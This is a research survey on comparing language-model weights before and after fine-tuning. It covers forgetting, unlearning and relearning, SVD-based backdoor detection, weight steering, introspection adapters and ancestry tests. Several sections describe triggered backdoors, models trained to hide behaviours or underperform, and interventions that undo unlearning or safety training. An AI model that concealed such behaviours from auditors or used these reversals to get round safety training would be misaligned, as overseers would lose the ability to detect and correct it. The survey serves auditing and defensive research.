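A report of a weight difference should state the number format of both files and any conversion. Rounding a float32 model to bfloat16 changes nearly every weight, by up to 0.4%, without any training. Anyone who compares a float32 original with a bfloat16 fine-tuned version should therefore round the original to bfloat16 first.

Reports that count changed weights should also give the tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as no change. For two files in the same format, the simplest test is whether the stored values are identical. Using a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 instead raised the share of DeepScaleR's weights counted as unchanged from 54% to 77%.

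Anyone reporting a weight comparison should say whether they compared master weights or the rounded copies. Comparing master weights shows how training moved the model, including movements too small to affect any output yet, while comparing the rounded copies shows the difference between the models people run. Developers seldom publish master weights, so an outside auditor who finds that 80% of the weights are identical cannot tell whether training left them alone or moved them too little to change their rounded values.

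## How well weight distance predicts forgetting and relearning

A correctly measured weight distance is useful only if it predicts something people care about. Researchers have tested whether it predicts forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns a new task, and relearning, in which further training brings back knowledge that unlearning should have removed.

### Distances along one training run

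In an early test, Benjamin and colleagues directly compared weight distance with functional distance as an image classifier trained. The two distances rose together when measured from the starting weights, but were mostly negatively correlated when measured from one pass through the data to the next. Between single updates, they were correlated late in training but less so early on, when the network learned fastest.

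Weight distance and functional distance from the starting model both grow during training, so their correlation is weak evidence that weight distance measures functional change. Any two quantities that grow over time are correlated, whether or not one depends on the other.

The ratio of output change to weight change also fell during training. It settled only after about 60 passes, when the error on test images stopped falling, although the network's weights and function kept changing. Anyone who calculated the ratio from the first few passes would therefore overestimate the functional changes in later ones.

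Benjamin and colleagues also asked which distance to restrict to keep a network from forgetting. Their network learned eight versions of a handwritten-digit task in sequence, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Penalizing changes in the network's outputs on 1,024 stored examples preserved accuracy on the first version better than elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes weight changes scaled by Fisher information. But it did not beat Synaptic Intelligence, which also penalizes weight changes and scales each penalty by how much that parameter has contributed to the loss. Limiting weight changes can therefore work at least as well as limiting output changes, provided the penalty protects the right weights.

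### Which measures predict forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues compared many predictors of forgetting in a three-layer network. They first trained it on two tasks together, judging whether a handwritten digit is even or odd and recognising items of clothing. In the digit task, the network chooses one of the ten digits and is right if its choice has the correct parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers for a picture of a 4. Many output distributions therefore solve the task perfectly, much as many texts can answer the same question.

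They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. In the supervised runs, the labels followed one arbitrary distribution out of the many correct ones. In the RL runs, the network received a reward for any digit with the right parity. They fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each measure of change. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that each curve explains.

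| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Outputs: KL divergence, with the original model as $P$ | 0.96 |
| Outputs: KL divergence, with the new model as $P$ | 0.93 |
| Outputs: total variation (half the sum of absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Outputs: L2 distance between the probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weights: spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights: Fisher-weighted L2 distance | 0.58 |
| Weights: L1 distance (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |
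| Activations: L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Activations: L1 distance | 0.52 |

The weight measures have some predictive value, but much less than KL divergence. The Fisher-weighted distance even had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers computed its Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, whereas the output measures used only inputs from the new one. The table does not include plain L2 distance, the most widely used measure.

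The L2 distance between output probabilities did no better than the best weight measures, so measuring outputs is not enough by itself. One possible reason is that L2 distance barely changes when an already small probability falls close to zero. Suppose the original network gives two digits a probability of 0.5 each. If training changes these to 0.99 and 0.01, the L2 distance is 0.69 and the KL divergence is 1.6. If it changes them to 0.9999 and 0.0001, the L2 distance rises only to 0.71, but the KL divergence rises to 3.9.

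Shenfeld and colleagues also deliberately varied the KL divergence, which gives better evidence than a correlation. They calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy on the digits with the smallest KL divergence from the original network. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. Supervised training on data from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. In this network, the training targets mattered more than the training method.

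The ranking of the measures comes from this small network. In fine-tuning runs with language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% in the small network. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relation in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion on three tasks: following instructions, answering MMLU questions and playing Countdown. For each task, they compared RL, supervised training on the model's own correct answers, and supervised training on a larger model's answers. Across the 18 resulting models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit explains only 27% of the variation in forgetting.

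In both models and on all three tasks, RL produced the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues would expect. But in four of six comparisons between the two kinds of supervised training, the larger divergence came with less forgetting.

Divergences from different tasks are also hard to compare, because each is measured on the new task's own inputs. After RL on Countdown, the Llama model had a divergence of 70.6 and forgot nothing. After supervised training on its own MMLU answers, it had a divergence of 39.3 but lost an average of 34.6 percentage points on the other tests. Chen, Razin and colleagues did not test weight measures, so their results weaken the case for KL divergence but don't show whether weight distance predicts forgetting any better.

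### Relearning and knowledge that outputs do not show

Comparing outputs can fail completely to show whether a model has lost knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages until the KL divergence was close to zero, so the two models computed nearly the same function on such text.

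When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A network trained from random weights to reproduce that model's outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The formerly bilingual model's weights therefore still held knowledge of Korean that no longer showed in its outputs. A measure on the weights could in principle detect it.

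Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied the same problem in image classifiers that had to unlearn individual training examples. After unlearning, the classifiers got about 50% of these examples right. Further training on only the remaining data raised this to nearly 100%. They found this with a wide variety of unlearning methods, whereas a classifier retrained from scratch without the examples stayed at 50%. The recovered accuracy must therefore have come from information still in the weights.

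Siddiqui and colleagues argue that a model resists relearning better if unlearning moves its weights further from the original. They also use the loss barrier between the two models as an indicator of this resistance. The idea is plausible because a model retrained from scratch, which never contained the knowledge, also ends up far from the original. But this example doesn't show that a large distance means the knowledge is gone.

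Relearning is a useful test only in comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, because any model can learn a text from scratch. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues trained several Llama models for ten passes on data that included the unlearned text. The unlearned models reached between 0.75 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 means the model can reproduce the text without help. A model that had never seen the text reached 0.37.

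### Distance compared with a measure of placement

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues then tested how well L2 distance predicts relearning in language models. They had two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of a benchmark of invented personal profiles. Three of the unlearning methods, GradDiff, NPO and RMU, train the model further, which changes many weights a little. The other two, selective pruning and their own method, FRP, set a small share of the weights to zero.

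After unlearning, they trained each model for one pass on the unlearned and retained profiles together and measured how much more of the unlearned text it could then reproduce. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of raw values. A negative correlation means that models with a larger weight distance tended to relearn less.

| | L2 distance | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
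| 1 billion weights | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| 3 billion weights | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| Both together | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| Both together, without FRP | −0.10 | −0.74 |

Even the weak correlation for distance mainly reflects the difference between pruning and training. Pruning moved the weights by more than 80, compared with about 0.3 to 3 for unlearning by training. Among the nine smaller models that unlearned by training, the correlation calculated from the paper's detailed results is about +0.25, so models whose weights moved further tended to relearn slightly more.

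The loss barrier did no better. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues tested 42 models from the three training methods and FRP, and the barrier was zero for all of them, so it could not be used to rank them.

#### How the alignment score works

The alignment score depends on which weights an update changes. In a linear layer, the gradient of the weight $W_{ij}$ is proportional to its input $x_j$. If that input is nonzero on the unlearned text but always zero on the retained text, training on the retained text alone cannot change the weight, so an earlier change to it should persist.

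The method runs the original model on samples of both kinds of text and records the typical size of each input, $x_j^f$ on the text to forget and $x_j^r$ on the text to retain. It then computes how important each weight is for one compared with the other:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $D$ contains the squared weight changes, the score is

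$$\cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D).$$

The score is high if the update mostly changes weights that matter for the text the model is meant to forget. Multiplying the whole update by ten doesn't change the score, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length.

#### Random damage also moves the weights far

The second term of the score matters because some updates damage a model without removing anything in particular. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues applied several changes to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then trained it on harmless text and tested its hazardous cybersecurity knowledge again. They used the noise experiment described earlier as a control. Gradient ascent, an older unlearning method, trains a model to make the unwanted text less probable.

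| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | L2 distance | Cybersecurity before retraining (%) | Cybersecurity after retraining (%) | MMLU before retraining (%) | Alignment score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 78.8 | – |
| Noise of 0.004 | 404 | 56.2 | 53.5 | 74.0 | 0.39 |
| Gradient ascent | 289 | 25.5 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 0.05 |
| RMU | 26 | 47.9 | 55.2 | 78.2 | 0.19 |
| FRP | 443 | 42.9 | 41.7 | 66.8 | 9.20 |

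Based on distance, the noisy model and the gradient-ascent model should both resist relearning well, and neither regained much knowledge. But the noise had removed almost no knowledge in the first place, and gradient ascent had left the model at chance level on both tests. The score ranks both far below FRP. Without its second term, the score would have ranked the noise above FRP, because noise changes the weights that matter for the unwanted text as much as it changes all the others.

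Chen, Hsieh and colleagues also compared updates that moved the weights nearly the same distance. In the smaller Llama model, that distance was 120.1 for selective pruning and 122.8 for FRP. Retraining then raised the share of text the model could reproduce by 0.144 after selective pruning and by 0.049 after FRP. Distance alone therefore cannot explain the difference in relearning. But FRP had also damaged the model more, lowering its usefulness score on other material to 0.37, compared with 0.50 for selective pruning.

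#### Where the alignment score fails

The score separates dense updates from selective ones well but ranks dense updates poorly, as the researchers acknowledge. For the smaller Llama model, the average scores (× 100) were 0.000 for NPO, 0.003 for GradDiff and 0.004 for RMU, compared with 0.39 for selective pruning. The ranking of the three training methods was backwards, since RMU had the highest score but relearned the most, and NPO had the lowest score but relearned the least. The order was the same in the larger model.

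The published correlations for the score may also be too strong. The paper lists the distance, score and relearning for individual models, and recalculating the correlations from these figures gives exactly the published values for distance, but not for the score. Without FRP, the recalculated score correlation is about −0.3 for each Llama model, where the paper reports −0.85 and −0.71. Rounding in the listed scores cannot explain such a large gap. The noise and equal-length comparisons do not depend on these correlations, so the case against distance holds even if the alignment score is a mediocre predictor.

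The result also depends on the definition of importance. When the researchers measured importance with squared gradients, as in the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, instead of activations, the correlation for the smaller model changed from −0.92 to +0.57. Their theoretical argument covers only retraining on retained text. If the retraining data includes the unlearned text, that text activates the silent inputs again, and the weights on those inputs can change.

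### Repeated training texts and later damage

Weight distance can reveal something about how a developer trained a model, even if it doesn't predict what will happen to the model later. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to maths problems. All the main models received 140 updates of 32 examples each, but the examples differed:

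- The drilled model saw 579 solutions about eight times each.
- The once-trained model saw 4,480 solutions once each.
- The fresh-solution model saw the same 579 problems as the drilled one equally often, but with a new solution each time.

All three then solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh next trained each adapter on everyday instructions unrelated to maths. After one pass through this data, the drilled model's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.0%. In a harsher test, with only 20 updates but three times the learning rate, it fell to 59.3%. The other two models stayed at about 95% in both tests, so the fragility came from repeating the same texts rather than from having few problems.

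For each model, Sheikh compared the relative weight change before the harsher test with the accuracy lost in that test. In models drilled for about eight passes, the weights had changed by 2.0% to 2.8%, and accuracy fell by between 12 and 62 points. In every other model except one drilled for five passes, the weights had changed by at most 1.2%, and accuracy fell by no more than 1.7 points. Sheikh noticed this separation only after most of the results were in, so it needs confirmation on new models.

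Among the six models drilled for about eight passes, weight change did not predict how much accuracy they lost. One model's weights changed by 2.50% and its accuracy fell by 12 points, while another's changed by 2.22% and its accuracy fell by 62 points. The correlation between weight change and accuracy loss, calculated from Sheikh's figures, is about 0.87 across all 19 models but only 0.07 among these six. A high correlation across a mixed set of models may therefore show only that weight distance separates two groups.

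In one case, weight change tracked fragility better than a measure on the outputs did. Sheikh also measured how much less probable the original model's solutions had become after training. The drop was large for the drilled models, but it was nearly as large for a model trained once on solutions that the original model had generated with less randomness. That model was not fragile, and its weights had moved by only 0.61%, about as far as those of the other once-trained model.

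#### The same weights, but a different later loss

Continuing to train the same adapter made the damage worse. A LoRA update is a product $BA$, and one training step changes it by approximately

$$\Delta(BA) \approx B\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,A .$$

A step of a given size in $B$ and $A$ moves the full weights further when $B$ and $A$ are already larger. The drilled adapter's $B$ was twice as large as the once-trained adapter's, and five updates of the harsher test moved the drilled adapter's weights 2.4 times as far.

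Sheikh then merged the drilled adapter into the model's weights and trained a new adapter on top. Merging hardly changes the combined model's weights or outputs, so its distance from the original stays practically the same. One pass through the instruction data now did not reduce accuracy, which ended at 96.2%. The harsher test still lowered it to 86.4%, a much smaller loss than when training continued on the old adapter. No measure of distance between the original and the drilled model can predict both the larger and the smaller loss, because the loss depends on whether later training continues the old adapter or starts a new one.

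The adapter also does not fully explain the fragility. A new adapter moves the weights of the drilled and once-trained models almost equally far, yet the drilled model lost 9.4 points more in the harsher test. This figure comes from a single run.

### When distance does predict the outcome

Weight distance works best when someone applies the same method to the same model and data and varies only how much of it they apply. For example, the table shows how much accuracy Sheikh's drilled model lost in the harsher test after different numbers of passes through the same kind of training data.

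| Passes | Relative weight change | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.25% | 0.9 |
| 3.3 | 0.75% | 1.1 |
| 5.0 | 1.35% | 9.5 |
| 7.7 | 2.40% | 36.1 |

Before training the five-pass model, Sheikh predicted that its weight change would be about 1.4%, between those of the robust and the fragile models. Its loss was also between theirs. However, loss is far from proportional to weight change, since tripling the change from 0.25% to 0.75% made almost no difference. The number of passes would have predicted the loss as well as the weight change did.

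Unlearning shows a similar pattern. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues used FRP to set between 0.5% and 10% of the feedforward weights in the smaller Llama model to zero, which moved the weights a distance of 61 to 178. They then trained each version on the retained profiles. The further the weights had moved, the less the model relearned, with a Spearman correlation of about −0.86 (calculated from their results). But the model's usefulness on other material also fell as the distance increased, from 0.54 to 0.14.

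Lee, Foote and colleagues started from a model that had unlearned Korean. They reduced every weight by a fraction $\alpha$, which they varied, and added random noise in proportion to $\alpha$. They then trained each damaged copy to reproduce the outputs of the undamaged model, usually until it had regained at least 95% of that model's performance on English.

Resistance to relearning Korean increased roughly in proportion to $\alpha$ up to 0.8, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ made a noticeable difference. When the unwanted skills were multiplication and division, resistance improved meaningfully only from about $\alpha = 0.55$. The repaired models worked well, so the resistance cannot be just a side effect of damage to the model. But larger values of $\alpha$ also required more repair training, so the amount of training varied along with distance.

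Even when the model and method are fixed, weight distance can fail to predict relearning if the data change. When Chen, Hsieh and colleagues used NPO to unlearn 1%, 5% and 10% of the profiles, the larger Llama model's weights moved by 1.0, 2.0 and 2.6. After retraining on all the profiles, the share of unlearned text the model could reproduce rose by 0.07, 0.19 and 0.34. The model that had moved furthest relearned the most, which is the opposite of what the distance argument predicts. The same happened in all six combinations of training method and model size, though the differences were tiny for RMU on the smaller model. This is probably because unlearning more profiles requires moving the weights further and also leaves more unlearned text for the later training to restore.

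A developer can therefore calibrate weight distance by training at several doses and measuring the outcome at each. The calibration needs repeated runs and holds only for that model, method and data. When Sheikh trained the 9-billion-weight model on four sets of problems with the same recipe, the weights changed by 2.2% to 2.5% in every case, but the accuracy lost in the harsher test varied fivefold.

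## What weight differences reveal when their structure is read and not only their size

An L2 distance reduces an update with billions of entries to a single number, which leaves out the update's directions. The change to each weight matrix affects the layer's output strongly for some inputs and weakly for others, and pushes that output in particular directions. Several groups have used these directions to find out what fine-tuning taught a model, sometimes without seeing the training data.

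### Watching the leading directions of an update

A singular value decomposition splits a matrix update into simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

The vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ have length 1, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ are ordered from largest to smallest. For an input $h$, piece $i$ adds $\sigma_i (v_i \cdot h)\, u_i$ to the layer's output. So $v_i$ determines which inputs activate the piece, and $u_i$ is the direction in which the output moves. The squared Frobenius norm of the update is the sum of the $\sigma_i^2$, so it does not depend on either set of vectors.

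Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the $u_i$ to detect backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a secret phrase, the trigger. A gradient step on one example has rank one, so repeated training on prompts with the same trigger should build up a piece whose $v$ resembles the $h$ those prompts produce. If that piece has singular value 3, and $v \cdot h$ is 0.05 on ordinary text and 2 on text with the trigger, then it moves the output along $u$ by 0.15 in the first case and by 6 in the second.

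The method has four steps:

1. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones in the two matrices of each layer that write to the residual stream.
2. Take the 20 leading $u_i$ of each difference, which gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction.
4. Flag any new conversation that falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

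If a new ordinary conversation resembles the $n-1$ earlier ones, it has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new minimum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new maximum. With $t$ directions, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most $2t/n$, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The false alarm rate in the backdoor experiments was below 1%.

The researchers tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type, in models that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. In seven of them, the method flagged at least 99.8% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's answer. In the other two, it flagged 93.3% and 66.7%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lowest figure to trigger words, such as "2024", that also occur in ordinary conversations, but retraining with rarer trigger words raised it only to 69.7%.

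Another method flagged prompts by how far the fine-tuned model's activations lay from the original's, regardless of direction. On five models with backdoors planted during RL, it caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts at a false alarm rate of 2%. The singular-vector method caught at least 98.7% in each model, with fewer false alarms. The direction of the change therefore contained information beyond its size.

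The largest singular values do not always mark the most important directions. In one of the five models, a direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest ranked only twelfth by singular value in its matrix. As with the spectral norm, a large value has little effect if real inputs hardly activate the piece. A piece with $\sigma = 5$ and $v \cdot h = 0.1$ adds 0.5 to the output, while one with $\sigma = 1$ and $v \cdot h = 2$ adds 2. A larger change in the output may also have little or no effect on later layers. RL updates could be particularly hard to analyze this way, since they are often nearly full-rank and may avoid the directions that the original matrices amplify most, though the method worked on all five RL-trained models here.

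#### Unlearned topics and ordinary fine-tuning

The same directions can reveal what a developer tried to remove. Zhong and Raghunathan flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model that had unlearned the books, but only 36% of conversations about hazardous knowledge in a model that had unlearned it with RMU. Removing the flagged directions from the RMU model's activations as it ran recovered 77% of its original performance on a test of hazardous biology and 39% on one of cybersecurity. In another model, trained to break off harmful answers, the same kind of intervention combined with a short prompt prefix raised the success rate of attacks from 9.6% to 82.1%. These results are good evidence that the directions help cause the behaviour, but the interventions also give attackers a way to undo safety training.

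To audit ordinary models, the researchers ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B. For each direction, another language model summarised the conversations with the most extreme similarities to it. The summaries mentioned emojis for 26 directions in Qwen, two in Llama and one in OLMo. On 50 prompts where emojis would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method correctly identified Qwen as the model that used emojis most, but nobody could have predicted from the number of directions that OLMo uses them about four times as often as Llama.

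The method needs the original weights and ordinary conversations, but no labelled examples or training data. Monitoring doesn't require knowing the trigger in advance, though an audit can find a behaviour only if it occurs somewhere in the conversations. Someone could defeat the subtraction by reordering the coordinates of the fine-tuned model's residual stream, which leaves its outputs unchanged. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that one could detect this from the size of the weight difference, so raw distance is a useful check here.

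### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunes

If someone already knows which behaviour to look for, they can construct a direction for it. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a method called contrastive weight steering. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on answers that show a behaviour, such as flattery, and another copy on answers that show its opposite. To produce the answers, they instruct the model to behave in each way, then leave the instruction out of the training data. With $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ for the two updates, the behaviour direction is

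$$w = \theta_+ - \theta_- = \tau_+ - \tau_- .$$

Both updates also contain changes unrelated to the behaviour, for example because both sets of answers have the same format. If $\tau_+ = s + b$ and $\tau_- = s - b$, where $s$ is the shared part, then $s$ cancels and $w = 2b$. The shared part will not cancel this neatly in real updates. The researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of $w$ to its weights or subtracting it.

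Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged. Compared with this method, weight steering often carried over better to questions unlike the training examples before it damaged general abilities. Weight steering also reduced the flattery that fine-tuning on a task had introduced, while keeping the gains on the task.

The direction can include more than the intended behaviour. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compares weight steering with an edit restricted to a circuit, a small part of the network. When the researchers adjusted both so that the models refused harmful requests equally often, weight steering almost always led to more refusals of harmless ones.

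The direction can also be used to detect misalignment. In work on weight steering, researchers built an "evil" direction and measured its cosine similarity with the updates of other fine-tuned models. With a few exceptions, the similarity distinguished updates that cause emergent misalignment from control updates. The method doesn't require a prompt on which the model misbehaves, which matters if the behaviour is rare. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the update, so the result is not due to misaligned models having moved further from their starting weights.

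It is hard to say what counts as a high similarity. Two random vectors with a billion entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00003, so even 0.01 would be far more than chance would produce. But two fine-tunes of one model can change its weights in similar ways for ordinary reasons, such as both training it to give short answers. Harmless fine-tunes of the same model are therefore a better baseline than random vectors. The method uses the original weights and examples of the behaviour and its opposite, and detection requires no activations. However, it gives only one number for one behaviour that somebody thought to test.

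### Training a model to describe its own update

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, wanted a description in words. They fine-tuned many copies $M_i$ of a model, each with a known change, and wrote down the correct answer $y_i$ to a question $q$ such as "What topic were you trained on?". They then trained a single LoRA adapter $A$ to work on top of all the copies by minimising

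$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q),$$

where $M_i \oplus A$ is copy $i$ with the adapter added. If the adapter learns a general skill, it should also produce correct answers on new fine-tuned copies. They call the method diff interpretation tuning.

In the first test, each of 4,760 rank-one updates made the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only if the prompt began with a certain code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 updates and tested it on the other 100. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 by how close they came to the true topic. For Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model directly. The adapter did almost as well, at 4.66, when an invisible character replaced the code.

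In the second test, each update came from 100 invented news stories about one event, and the adapter had to produce the headline, which the stories never contained. The adapter scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B. But an adapter trained on topics scored only 1.25 on headlines, and one trained on headlines scored 1.22 on topics, so neither had learned to describe updates in general.

Adapters trained to report the trigger, a three-digit code, instead of the topic got none of the 100 test cases right in any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that a network can recognise a code without storing it in a form it can easily output, much as a program can check a password against a scrambled copy.

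#### More varied training

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained on larger models and eight kinds of planted behaviour, and added a DPO stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained not to admit their hidden behaviours. A language-model auditing agent, allowed ten guesses per model, found the behaviour in 59% of attempts with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best other tool that uses the model's internals.

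The adapter was worse at finding the purpose behind many behaviours. One test model had learned to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during RL. The adapter revealed 16 of them, compared with two without it, but the model never said it was trying to get high scores.

Models with the adapter often falsely report behaviours from the adapter's training set. In two models trained to underperform on purpose, 33% of the answers mentioned underperformance, compared with 16% of the answers from models without this behaviour. A single report is therefore weak evidence, and an auditor should test any reported behaviour directly.

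These methods require the original model and hundreds or thousands of labelled fine-tunes, though the finished adapter takes little compute to run. It is also unclear whether the adapters interpret weights, because an adapter never receives the weight difference as an input. It runs inside the changed model and may respond only to the activations that the changed weights produce. Shenoy and colleagues found that a rank-one adapter in a single layer reached 69% of the full adapter's performance, which suggests that the information was already accessible in the activations.

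### Traces in the activations on unrelated text

A simpler method compares activations without training an adapter. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first five token positions, they took the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations and averaged it over all texts.

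Averaging over 10,000 texts preserves any constant shift and shrinks the parts that vary independently between texts about a hundredfold. The shift also has a simple relation to the weights. For a single linear layer whose inputs stay the same,

$$\mathbb{E}_x[\Delta W h(x)] = \Delta W\, \mathbb{E}_x[h(x)],$$

so the average difference is what the update does to the average input. The singular vectors instead describe the directions in which the update has its largest possible effect.

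To interpret the average difference, the researchers identified the tokens it makes more likely and also added it to the model's activations during text generation. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "Culinary", and adding the difference led the model to answer a request for a joke with text about cakes. The researchers studied 33 narrowly trained models, including some trained on false facts and some on harmful advice. An agent that received these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the broad subject of training in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation results did so in 39%.

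The traces probably come from overfitting. If all the training texts are about baking, a model can lower its loss by favoring baking whatever the input. When the researchers replaced this component of the activations with the original model's, predictions of the training texts got worse, and in two of three models, predictions of ordinary text improved.

More varied training weakened the traces, as it should if this explanation is right. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training texts reduced them substantially. With equal numbers of both, no agent reached an average grade above 2 out of 5. The models still learned the false facts, though in some cases less firmly. Ordinary chat-tuning, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant, left little or no trace, although it changes a model's behaviour much more broadly than training on a few false facts does.

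Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistically easy test cases. The warning also applies to methods that analyse weight differences, since most of these methods' successes come from models with a single planted behaviour. Comparing activations requires both models and some ordinary text, but no labels.

### Changes that nobody planted

The audits of Qwen, Llama and OLMo are one test of the method on realistic fine-tuning, but nobody had a full list of what it should have found. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) built a test with known answers in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of two models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and measured how each version's compliance with harmful requests had changed in 13 categories, such as fraud and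 cyberattacks. The developers may not have intended any of these changes.

The researchers trained adapters to make the models report whether they had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. One was an ordinary LoRA adapter. The other, DAIA, receives two separate inputs at each layer: the output of the original weights and what the update adds to it. The table gives the share of correct answers for fine-tuned models not used to train the adapters.

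| Correct answers (%) | Qwen3-14B, familiar categories | Gemma3-12B, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B, new categories | Gemma3-12B, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Classifier on activations | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| LoRA adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| DAIA | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

DAIA was more accurate than always giving the most common answer by between 7 and 8 points in three of the four columns, but by less than 1 point for Gemma in new categories. The LoRA adapter, which is similar to those that did so well on planted behaviours, was less accurate than the constant answer in three columns. But accuracy overrates a constant answer when one answer is common. On a score that weights the three answers equally, DAIA reached 43.5 for Qwen in new categories, compared with 21.7 for the constant answer.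 For Gemma, the scores were 26.3 and 22.5.

Some of the errors may be in the labels. Three of the four new categories had at most 35 test prompts, so the measured changes in safety are uncertain. Even so, the results suggest that current methods are much worse at describing diffuse side effects than planted behaviours. DAIA's better results suggest that it helps to separate the update's contribution from that of the original weights.

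### Testing for shared ancestry

Raw weight distance is much better at showing where a model came from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that developers name no parent for more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, and that nobody verifies the parents they do name.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned weight distance into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. If two models started from separate random weights, the order of the neurons in one is unrelated to the order in the other, so reordering the first model's neurons should not make it systematically closer to the second or further away. The researchers made 99 reordered copies of the first model and measured the L2 distance from each to the second. If the original model is closer than every copy, the $p$-value is 0.01, meaning that this would happen by chance in only one of a hundred unrelated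 pairs.

The reordered copies give a scale for judging a raw distance. Suppose two related models are 60 apart and their reordered copies lie at about 140, while two unrelated models with smaller weights are 50 apart and their reordered copies lie at about 50. The related models are further apart, but only their distance is far below that of their reordered copies. Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that L2 distance is unreliable because related models are sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. With the reordered copies as a reference, L2 distance identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture.

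A second test pairs each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other. In related models, most neurons pair with the one in the same position, whereas in unrelated models the pairing is random. The test gave $p$-values too small for the computer to represent, even for a descendant of Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens.

Someone could evade both tests by reordering the neurons of a copied model. But in the feedforward blocks of Llama models, each neuron computes two values with separate sets of incoming weights and multiplies them, so any reordering has to move both sets together. A third test matches the neurons of two models twice, once by each value, and checks whether the two matchings agree. They agreed in every related pair of models, even after the researchers replaced individual feedforward blocks with new ones trained from scratch to imitate them. This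 test has no proven error rate, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs looked consistent with chance.

#### Relatives with different shapes, and mixtures

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, look for more distant relations, such as between the 3-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5. Their matrices have different shapes, so nobody can subtract one from the other. The researchers instead compute the size of each layer's matrices,

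$$t(W) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

and correlate the pattern of sizes across layers between the two models, stretching the shorter pattern if necessary. They call $t(W)$ spectral energy, but it is the Frobenius norm of the matrix. On a collection of more than 110 pairs, this separated models of the same series from unrelated ones better than earlier methods did. Reordering and rotation do not change the Frobenius norm, so they cannot hide the pattern. Rescaling could, because someone can enlarge one matrix in a layer and shrink the next by a different factor in every layer.

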